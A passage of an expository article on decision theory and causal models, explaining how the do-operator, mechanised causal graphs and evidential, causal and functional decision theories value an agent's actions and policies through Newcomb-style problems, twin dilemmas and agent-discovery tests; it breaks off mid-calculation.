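# Causal interventions on an agent's own policy: how to define the value of actions the agent might take

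## Actions, policies and the do-operator

A causal intervention on an agent's own policy is a way to value actions the agent might take. A modeller builds a causal model that includes the agent, sets the agent's action (or its policy, the whole rule by which it acts) to something other than what would have happened, and computes the resulting expected utility, which is a counterfactual value. The method combines decision theory, which studies how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose, with the theory of causal models that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed from the 1980s on.

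Every planner needs values of this kind, because it compares many courses of action and takes only one. A chess program choosing among thirty legal moves needs a value for each, including the twenty-nine it rejects. These values are easy to define in chess because the program is not part of the board, and the position holds no information about the program except the moves it has made. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses "dualistic" for models that separate the agent from its environment in this way, and "physicalistic" for models in which the agent is part of the environment it reasons about. In a physicalistic model, an action causes later events and is also evidence about the earlier facts that led the agent to take it. In the paper's example, looking at cat pictures online is a means of procrastinating and may also be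 a sign of bad air in the room. An agent deciding whether to look at the pictures must settle whether the possibility of bad air counts against looking.

### Histories, policies and values

In the setting that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent and its environment take turns: the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a percept e (what the agent observes), which has utility u(e). The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might face, including the many it will never reach. A policy can also be random, with π(a | h) the probability of action a after history h, as in Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026). The agent cares about the total utility of its percepts up to some fixed last step.

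The value of a policy, V(h; π), is the expected sum of the utilities still to come when π chooses every remaining action. The value of an action followed by a policy, V(h, a; π), is the expected sum when the agent takes a now, whether or not π prescribes it, and π chooses from the next step on. For a policy without randomness:

V(h; π) = V(h, π(h); π)

V(h, a; π) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(hae; π)]

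Here hae is the history h extended by a and e, and the value is zero once the last step has passed. Suppose two steps remain and π always presses a button. Each press yields utility 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and waiting yields 0. Then V(h; π) is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. An agent with policy π never waits, but waiting once and then following π has value 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The term P(e | h, a) has one meaning for the chess program, but it can be ambiguous for an agent inside its environment. A hidden state s, consisting of facts the agent cannot observe, may influence both its actions and its percepts. "The probability of e if the agent does a" then has two readings, which can give very different probabilities.

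### Observing a variable and setting it

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a conference paper that first appeared in 1994, Pearl (2013) uses a barometer to explain the difference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who sees a low reading has a reason to expect a storm, but someone who forces the needle down has learned nothing about the weather. Ordinary probability theory offers only conditioning for both cases. Conditioning on a low reading discards the possibilities in which the reading is not low and rescales the rest, so that P(storm | low) = P(storm and low) / P(low). This changes beliefs about the causes of the reading as well as its effects, which is right for the observer but wrong for the person who forced the needle down.

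To tell the two apart, a modeller needs more than a list of probabilities. A causal graph supplies what is missing. Its nodes are variables, an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly influences, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Write paᵢ for the parents of xᵢ, meaning the variables with arrows into it. The joint probability is then a product with one factor for each variable:

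P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Each factor describes one mechanism. The do-operator sets a variable xⱼ to a value b and strikes out the factor that normally produces it:

P(all variables except xⱼ | do(xⱼ = b)) = ∏ P(xᵢ | paᵢ), with i running over every variable except j

Wherever xⱼ is a parent of another variable, it takes the value b. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into xⱼ and keeps the arrows out of it. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) lists several names for the formula, with their sources: the g-formula (Robins, 1986), the manipulated density (Spirtes and colleagues, 2000) and the truncated factorization (Pearl, 2009).

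Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, apply it to a garden. The season influences both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, rain and sprinkler both wet the pavement, and a wet pavement may be slippery. The full product is

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

and turning the sprinkler on by hand removes the third factor. To put invented numbers on this, let there be two equally likely seasons. In the dry one the sprinkler runs 80% of the time and rain has a probability of 10%; in the wet one the figures are 20% and 60%. An observer who finds the sprinkler running infers an 80% chance of the dry season, and so a 20% chance of rain (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6). A person who switches it on has no reason to move from even odds on the season, and the chance of rain stays at 35%.

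Pearl shows that intervening on a variable can change the probabilities only of variables downstream of it. He also shows that setting a variable and observing it give the same probabilities for an outcome if, once the variable's value is known, its parents provide no further information about that outcome. This condition holds trivially when an agent's choice has no causes in the model, which is why the problem doesn't arise for the chess program.

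The formula relies on the graph's arrows being causally correct, and a graph can reproduce every probability correctly while misstating the causes. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give an example in which someone predicts an agent's decision. An arrow from the decision to the prediction captures the correlation between them, but applying the do-operator to that graph makes the decision appear to cause a prediction that came before it. They fix this by adding a common cause, the agent's predisposition, with arrows to both the decision and the prediction.

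### Newcomb's problem

That example is the standard test case for the two readings. Nozick (1969) first published it, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take one box. We assume the predictor is right about 99% of the agents who take one box and 99% of those who take two.

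The hidden state s here is the content of the opaque box. For a single decision the two readings are

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a) when the agent conditions on its action

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) × P(s) when it intervenes on its action

and they differ only in the last factor. Conditioning lets the action change the agent's belief about the box. Taking one box makes it 99% likely that the box is full, and taking both makes it 1% likely:

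One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Intervening on the action does not change the agent's probability q that the box is full. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

The second pair of values still depends on q, which depends on the agent's self-model, its probability distribution over its own actions. An agent that gives probability p to taking one box should set q, the chance of a full box, to 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p).

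| Probability the agent gives to taking one box | Chance that the box is full | Value of do(one box) | Value of do(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 100% | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

So an agent can use this method to rank its options correctly and still estimate their values poorly. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, but it matters when the agent must compare playing with an outside option, such as a fee for not playing.

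Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend the action with the highest expected utility, but evidential decision theory calculates that utility by conditioning on the action, and causal decision theory by intervening on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits the distinction to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 separated an act's value as news from its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants. Early versions of causal decision theory were formulated without graphs. Gibbard and Harper used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I took both boxes, the opaque one would be full", while Brian Skyrms and David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about the things an act cannot influence. All these versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*,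 restates the evidential and causal rules in structural equations and defines each expectation relative to the agent's own model, since the agent maximises expected utility according to that model, which may be wrong.

### Where the two rules come apart

The rules conflict even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. With accuracy R, conditioning favours one box when R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, or when R is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that Nozick expected everyone to take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and doubts that Nozick was right.

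Neal also notes that it is easy to misuse the 99% figure in the evidential calculation. The figure describes agents in general, but the agent needs the probability given its action *and everything else it knows*. In a published story he discusses, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking both.

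Conditioning leaves the agent better off in Newcomb's problem but worse off in the toxoplasmosis problem, which Everitt and colleagues discuss alongside it. In this problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Half the population is infected, and 80% of the infected would pet a kitten if offered one, compared with 20% of the healthy. Petting adds 1 to the agent's utility and the illness subtracts 10. Conditioning on the action gives an expected utility of −7 for petting and −2 for abstaining, so the evidential agent abstains. Intervening on the action gives −4 and −5, so the causal agent pets the kitten. Since abstaining cures nobody, the evidential agent gives up a pleasure only to avoid bad news. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by the utility it obtains, and conclude that neither rule can be the definitive one.

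The 80% and 20% figures are open to the same doubt as Neal's 99%. Sjölander considers a parallel case, in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and observes that an agent who follows either theory chooses based on its theory and its model of the world. The lesion can affect the choice only by affecting one of these. If it affects neither, the correlation must come from people who decide some other way. An agent that knows it is deciding by calculation therefore has reason to doubt that the population figures apply to it.

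The two rules also need different inputs. Conditioning on an action works only if the agent gives it a positive probability, because P(s | a) is otherwise undefined, and Everitt and colleagues impose this condition on every action in their model. The do-operator avoids the condition by deleting the factor that holds that probability, but using it requires knowledge of the direction of causation. MacDermott and colleagues note that observing similar agents is enough to estimate the evidential values, while estimating the causal ones in principle requires an experiment that assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

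Philosophers remain split over Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey that drew 931 responses, 31.4% favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. The main argument for one box is that those who take it end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Neal agrees with them when the predictor works from statistical patterns. But he thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, in which case the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Its choice may then cause the box to be filled, and with that arrow added to the causal graph, the same decision rule recommends taking one box.

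According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal decision theorists also concede that it can be rational, before the predictor arrives, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational once the money is in place. On this view, the disposition and the act have different values. A graph whose only node for the agent is its act can't represent the disposition's value.

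A modeller therefore has to decide what the model should contain before computing anything, and in particular whether it needs a variable for the agent's policy. The next decisions are whether the agent's own choice counts as an intervention, whether to set one action or the whole policy, and what later behaviour to assume when valuing a present action. If the agent is to predict that behaviour itself, it needs a self-model and an account of what it may learn from its past actions and present intentions. The modeller then has to check the resulting policy. The modeller needs further definitions if others can override the agent's later actions, or if a goal refers to a policy the agent does not follow.

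## Putting the agent's policy into the causal model

An intervention can set only a variable that the model contains. In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the predisposition that causes both the decision and the forecast is close to a policy. But the modeller adds it by hand for that problem, and must decide again for each new problem what the common cause is and what it influences. Mechanised causal graphs instead add the policy by a general rule.

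### Mechanised causal graphs

The modeller starts from an ordinary causal graph and gives every variable V an extra parent, its mechanism variable Ṽ. The value of Ṽ fixes how V depends on its other parents, so each value amounts to a complete table of probabilities for V. For a decision D, the mechanism variable D̃ is the decision rule. An agent's policy is the collection of its decision rules, and an agent that makes only one decision has a policy with one rule in it. The product formula for the joint probability keeps its shape, with the mechanisms written in:

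P(x₁, …, xₙ | x̃₁, …, x̃ₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁, x̃₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ, x̃ₙ)

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and reaching it has utility 1. The mechanism variables are the chance of slipping, the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse's decision rule. Trying to go right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left has an expected utility of 0.3.

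Mechanism variables can influence one another. If someone puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and the mouse learns this, the mouse will start going left. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow starts at the decision rule instead, because the forecast depends on how the agent decides.

MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem in three ways. In each, arrows run from the decision D and the forecast F to the payoff U.

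- The associational graph adds an arrow from D to F.
- The causal graph replaces that arrow with the predisposition, which has arrows to D and F.
- The mechanised graph has no predisposition. The decision rule D̃ has one arrow to D and another to F̃, the mechanism of the forecast, and F̃ has an arrow to F.

### Three expected utilities

With the decision rule in the graph, MacDermott and colleagues can write the main rival decision theories as three calculations on one model. Let O be whatever the agent observes before deciding, and let δ be a decision rule it might follow:

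Condition on the action (evidential decision theory): E[U | D = d, O = o]

Set the action (causal decision theory): E[U | do(D = d), O = o]

Set the decision rule (functional decision theory): E[U | do(D̃ = δ)]

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant, so we can omit O. Setting the action removes the arrow from D̃ to D, so the action carries no information about the rule and the chance of a full box does not change. Setting the decision rule keeps that arrow and changes everything downstream of the rule, including the forecast. The one-boxing rule is then worth $990,000 and the two-boxing rule $11,000, the same values that conditioning gives.

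In the toxoplasmosis problem, setting the decision rule gives the same answer as setting the action. The parasite may influence how the agent behaves, but the chance of infection is the same under either rule because the rule does not affect whether the agent has the parasite. The agent therefore pets the kitten. A policy intervention does well in both problems, while conditioning and setting the action each do well in only one.

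### Transparent Newcomb

In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only if it forecasts that the agent will take one box *on seeing the million there*. The graph gains an arrow from F to D because the agent sees the result of the forecast before deciding.

If the agent sees the million, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, whether the agent conditions on its action or sets it. Conditioning no longer favours taking one box, because the agent already knows what the box contains and its choice provides no further evidence about the contents.

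A decision rule for this problem has to give an action for each of the two things the agent might see, so there are four rules. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, their values are:

| Action if the million is there | Action if it is missing | Value of setting this rule |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
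| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

The best rule is to leave the $1,000 when the million is visible and take it when the million is absent. Its expected value is $990,010, because the agent gets the million 99% of the time and the $1,000 the other 1%.

Setting the rule would not produce this result if the agent also conditioned on what it saw. Given that the million is there, a rule of taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than a rule of taking one. The calculation for the decision rule does not condition on the agent's observation, O = o, and decision theorists call such methods "updateless". The agent still responds to what it sees, because the rule it chose specifies an action for each possible observation.

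MacDermott and colleagues support this with an argument from commitment. Agents that choose by conditioning on their action or by intervening on it can expect only $11,000 from Transparent Newcomb. Before the forecast, they would want to commit to taking one box if they see the million dollars. An agent that acts as it would have committed to act gets the same benefit without needing a way to commit.

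### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against another agent with identical source code, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

An agent that conditions on its action expects its twin to match it, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. An agent that sets its action holds fixed the probability p that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so it defects, and its twin does the same. The methods still conflict if the twins match only 90% of the time, because conditioning then gives 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

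The value of setting the decision rule depends on what "setting my policy" means. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two readings:

- On the physical reading, the intervention changes the program that results from compiling the source code on the agent's own machine. The source code is a common cause of both agents' rules, and the intervention cuts its influence on one of them. The twin still cooperates with probability p, so defecting is better by 1.
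- On the logical reading, the intervention changes what the source code computes wherever it runs. The twin's rule is then downstream of the agent's, and cooperating is worth 2 against 1 for defecting.

Under either reading, MacDermott and colleagues treat the prediction in both versions of Newcomb's problem as an effect of the agent's decision rule, so only the twin case distinguishes the two readings.

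| Method | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the action | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Set the action | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Set the decision rule, physical reading | One box | One box | Defect |
| Set the decision rule, logical reading | One box | One box | Cooperate |

### The case for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, adopt the logical reading. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which the agent's body carries out and which a twin or a predictor may also compute. Their agent has probabilities P, a graph G and observations x, and it chooses the action a that maximises

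E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The variable FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure on the inputs P, G and x. The agent doesn't need to condition on its observation x, because a different observation would lead it to set a different variable. This version sets one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to set the whole policy, but think the difference matters only in some multi-agent problems.

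They explain the logical link with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone considering what one might display should assume the other would display the same sum. They treat a good predictor as a second calculator because it contains a model of the agent's reasoning. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer contains no such model, so an agent deciding whether to smoke should hold the chance of cancer fixed. The same rule can therefore recommend both taking one box and smoking.

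The main argument for the theory is that its followers end up better off. In one of the paper's problems, a homeowner has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor learns the truth and writes to her asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying proves that the house has no termites, so conditioning on the action favours paying. But her policy for answering such letters doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the probability of termites is t, a policy of refusing costs her t × $1,000,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs (1 − t) × $1,000 more.

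Intervening on the action can also undervalue randomization. Suppose Death has perfectly predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. The traveller values survival at $1,000,000 and can pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give an even chance of escape. If the traveller intervenes on the action, Death's location doesn't depend on the choice, so at least one city seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival, and the coin looks worthless. If the traveller intervenes on the decision rule instead, Death's prediction still depends on the rule, and the coin is worth about half a million dollars.

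The theory also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to release information that would do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000, and makes the threat only after predicting that the victim will pay. Suppose also that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Always refusing then costs $900 on average and always paying costs $1,000, so under the theory the victim should refuse. If the error rate were above 0.1%, always paying would be better. But a victim who receives the threat and refuses is certain to lose $1,000,000, when paying $1,000 would prevent the loss. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because agents who always refuse rarely receive such threats.

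Some causal decision theorists accept the opposite consequence, that an agent should bind itself in advance to refuse, but should pay if it has not done so. The disagreement is over whether to judge a choice by its results from that point on or by the results of being an agent that makes it. Comparing total winnings cannot settle this without begging the question, because it already assumes that whole rules should be judged. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which their theory does worse than a rival, but they have no formal definition of fairness.

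### The objection from logical dependence

To use the logical reading, an agent needs a graph that shows what would change if its decision procedure had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to learn such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues judged that it was still unclear, even in principle, how an agent could learn what it needs to know. The physical reading is easier to investigate, because a researcher could randomly assign decision rules to similar agents, early enough for any predictor to study them, and record the results.

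Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, argues that there is a more fundamental problem. A mathematical function has exactly one output for a given input. If the agent's procedure outputs "cooperate", supposing that it outputs "defect" creates a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. An agent could then "prove" that the worse option leads to any utility at all.

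Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. An agent needs only a narrow part of this skill, such as working out how a predictor's forecast would change with the agent's output. They add that causal decision theory has a similar difficulty, because in a deterministic world an agent can take only one action and its other options are imaginary.

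These replies answer the argument from contradiction. Barnett assumes that one thing depends on another when the first follows logically from the second. He constructs this definition because Yudkowsky and Soares give none. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own formula, the do-operator recalculates only what lies downstream in a graph the agent already has, without deriving anything from a contradiction. But the replies do not explain where the graph comes from. The comparison with determinism fails here, because experiments can reveal what depends on a physical action.

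One way to avoid the problem is to condition on the decision rule, using E[U | D̃ = δ], which requires only the correlations between rules and outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues think this is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

Barnett prefers to keep the do-operator and make the policy variable wholly physical. It stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as its original source code. Suppose a professor writes a complete algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it. The policy variable is the writing on the whiteboard, and setting it changes both agents, so cooperation is the better policy. If the professor instead writes only "design an agent using your favourite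 decision theory", and the students happen to produce the same algorithm, the policy variable is one student's design. Setting it doesn't change the other agent, so defection is better. Functional decision theory recommends cooperation in both cases because the two agents compute the same function.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already proposed a cause behind the decision, in a 2012 defence of one-boxing that Barnett summarises. Spohn's "reflexive" graph of Newcomb's problem includes the agent's own decision situation as a variable, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. The agent decides using a reduced graph, which replaces this variable with an arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn says this arrow stands in for the omitted common cause and does not represent backward causation. Applying the do-operator to the reduced graph favours taking one box. Barnett believes the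 two theories are equivalent but finds Spohn's harder to use, because the values of its extra variable are entire decision problems instead of policies.

### Interventions before and after agents choose their policies

When a model contains other agents, the effect of an intervention also depends on whether they know about it in time to respond. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes post-policy interventions, which come after all agents have fixed their policies, from pre-policy interventions, which agents can take into account when choosing their policies. In a mechanised graph, a post-policy intervention sets an ordinary variable and a pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism variable. The effects of a pre-policy intervention can spread along the arrows between mechanisms, including arrows into other agents' decision rules.

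Their example is a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and who may go to university before applying for a job at a firm. University costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2, and the job is worth 5 to both. The firm sees only whether the worker went to university. It gains 3 if it hires a hard-working worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it rejects a hard-working one. Several pairs of policies are in equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own policy alone. In one, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone who didn't go. Its rule for graduates can be anything, because there are none.

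If someone forces the worker to attend university after the firm has fixed its hiring rule, the worker's expected utility can be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. This is because attending costs 1.5 on average and the firm may hire all graduates or none. If the firm knows beforehand that everyone must attend, it will expect half the graduates to be hard-working and will hire every graduate, so the worker's expected utility is 3.5. Hammond and colleagues also consider a publicly known lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. Attendance again carries no information about the worker, so the firm hires everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

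They note that the two kinds of intervention are essentially equivalent in a game with a single agent that remembers enough of what it has seen and done. With several agents, some may know about an intervention while others do not, as when the worker has heard of compulsory attendance and the firm has not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to these mixed cases and proves that four operations are enough to build any causal intervention on a game: setting an ordinary variable, setting a mechanism, adding an ordinary variable and removing one.

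### Testing whether something is a decision rule

So far the modeller has declared which variables are decisions. Kenton and colleagues offer a test, based on the idea that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

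To test for a decision rule, the experimenter first changes another mechanism and checks whether the suspected rule adapts, as the mouse's does when the cheese moves. The experimenter then cuts off all effects of the suspected decision and repeats the change. If the ice carries the mouse left or right at random whatever it tries to do, moving the cheese gives it no reason to adapt, so its rule should stop responding. A similar test identifies what the agent wants. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

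Kenton and colleagues use repeated trials to explain how one could set a mechanism in practice. The experimenter changes a mechanism by moving the cheese in every trial, so that the mouse can learn, and changes an ordinary variable by moving the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has settled into a habit. Measuring the mouse's decision rule requires watching many trials.

The result depends on where the modeller draws the system's boundary. An existing thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat passes the test only when the system includes its design process. A reinforcement learning policy that no longer learns also usually fails the test, while the training process that produced it passes. A real agent can fail too if it never learns of the change, so a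 negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The proof that the full procedure correctly identifies every decision assumes, among other things, that agents always choose optimally and break ties in a fixed way.

### Modelling errors

Connecting a prediction to the agent's action instead of its decision rule can make a problem impossible. In some versions of Transparent Newcomb, the predictor supplies the million if and only if it forecasts that the agent will end up taking one box. An agent that takes one box only when the million is missing will falsify every forecast, so no predictor could be 99% accurate about it. The causal graph then contains a loop, because the forecast and the decision depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making the forecast depend on the decision rule, for instance on what the agent would do if it saw the million.

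A modeller can also put the policy variable at the wrong point in time. Barnett discusses a researcher who has a copy of an agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 unless it pays $100. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay, and the agent can alter itself beforehand so that it can never pay. If the agent's causal model begins after the researcher obtained the code, the probability p of an attack is fixed. Altering itself then has an expected cost of $150p, and leaving itself alone has an expected cost of $100p, so the agent doesn't alter itself, which gives the researcher a reason to attack. If the policy variable is instead the original source code, the researcher's expectations depend on it, and a policy of self-alteration prevents the attack.

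Placing the policy variable too far back in the causal model causes a different error. In a deterministic universe, the initial state of the world fixes the agent's policy, but intervening on that state would make the agent appear to control everything. Barnett excludes the initial state because it does not implement the agent's decision procedure. He admits that it can be hard to decide what counts as part of the policy. If a modeller included the smoking lesion, the agent would appear to control whether it gets cancer.

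Treating the action as a single variable can hide some of its effects. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a computer's action arises from the activity of many transistors, and imagine an agent that may overheat when an action requires more computation. A model that omits the computation will assign too high a value to that action. This error shows up as a harm that recurs whenever the agent takes the action and that no arrow in the graph explains.

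The most basic error is to set a variable without saying how one could set it. A causal model needs a procedure for measuring each variable and another for setting it. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two modellers can agree on every probability and still disagree about the value of do(my policy = cooperate), because one imagines changing a single machine and the other imagines changing the result of a computation everywhere. More data about how twins behave will not resolve this disagreement, so the modellers have to write down the procedure they mean. "Replace the program on this machine" leaves the twin as it was, while "edit the source code before either machine compiles it" changes both agents by ordinary physical causation. Nobody could carry out "change what this function outputs", so a modeller who uses it has to justify each arrow out of the policy variable in some other way.

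## Deciding whether one's own choice counts as an intervention

The do-operator suits someone who acts on a system from outside, like a person who forces down a barometer's needle. An agent that applies it to its own action assumes that its choice comes from outside the model. This assumption is strange in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's record suggests that the agent's predisposition causes both its choice and the prediction. The agent may also need a probability for its own choice, but some philosophers deny that it can have one while still deciding.

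### One rule for both theories

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory is misplaced. In their view, both sides can follow the same rule of choosing the option with the highest conditional expected utility. The sides differ over whether to condition on the event that an action occurs or on an intervention that brings the action about.

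To represent the intervention, the modeller adds a variable I with an arrow into the action A and no arrows into I. For each action, I has a value that forces A to be that action. It also has a "no intervention" value, which lets A's usual causes determine A. Causal modellers assume the Causal Markov Condition, under which two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or the agent has learned something about one of their common effects. I has no causes in the model, so it is normally independent of everything A does not influence.

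In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on an intervention doesn't change q, the chance of a full box, so it favours taking both boxes. Conditioning on the action itself favours taking only one. On this account, causal decision theorists differ from evidential decision theorists in thinking that deciding is intervening.

But a person facing a very reliable predictor has good evidence that she is not intervening. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes how a two-boxer can respond that only an intervention is a genuine choice, and that the norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, she may be almost certain that she is not making a genuine choice, but she should still calculate as if she were. The predictor's record then doesn't change the theory's advice, but she bases her decision entirely on a possibility she considers remote.

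Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, had earlier rejected that response. An intervention requires a cause of the action that the model leaves out. If a predictor is right in every possible case, no such cause exists, because such a cause would sometimes make the prediction wrong. The same holds if the predictor is right 95% of the time and its errors are pure chance. In this second case, Stern thinks the agent should condition on its action, which gives an expected value of $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both.

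He contrasts this with Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but it does not influence her costume plans. Her decision is an intervention, so it gives her no reason to expect fatigue.

Some philosophers object that an agent has no decision to make if a perfect predictor has already forecast its choice. Stern answers, using an argument from Michael Dummett, that the agent doesn't yet know what it will do but knows it will do whatever it decides. Deciding therefore still rules out a possibility, even if earlier facts have settled what the agent will do.

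### Doubt about whether one is intervening

An agent may be unsure whether its choice is an intervention. Suppose it gives this a probability c, and the predictor is right 95% of the time. The obvious method is to average the two calculations:

One box: c × (q × $1,000,000) + (1 − c) × $950,000

Both boxes: c × (q × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + (1 − c) × $51,000

Taking both boxes is better only if c × $1,000 exceeds (1 − c) × $899,000. This requires c to be above 899/900, so taking one box is better if the doubt (1 − c) is greater than 1/900.

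Stern objects to this average. Suppose Moriah's plan might come from an obsession with Halloween, which also tends to get children ostracised at school. She then has some reason to worry about ostracism, but still none to worry about fatigue. The average counts both because it conditions on yellowish skin, regardless of how she came to have it. Stern proposes giving the agent's intention its own node, with arrows into it only from causes that might produce it, and conditioning on the intention.

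This version also handles a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and believes that only a psychopath would press it. She would like a world without psychopaths but cares much more about staying alive. If she treats pressing as an intervention and thinks she is probably not a psychopath, she should press, but if her intention has the same cause as psychopathy, pressing is evidence that she will die, so she should not press.

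In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment also lets the method depend on the causes of the choice. He favours evidential reasoning on the assumption that facts beyond the decision's influence determine the action.

### Doubt about the causal model

Even an agent that is certain it is intervening can go wrong by conditioning on the intervention. *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* works through an example in which a common cause links an action to an outcome. Let the action be smoking and the outcome cancer, and let I = 1 mean that the agent intervenes to smoke. The agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses about the chances:

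| Hypothesis | Chance that I = 1 | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Intervening has no effect on cancer under either hypothesis. But if the agent intervenes to smoke, this is evidence for H1, whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent's probability of cancer is then

P(cancer | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

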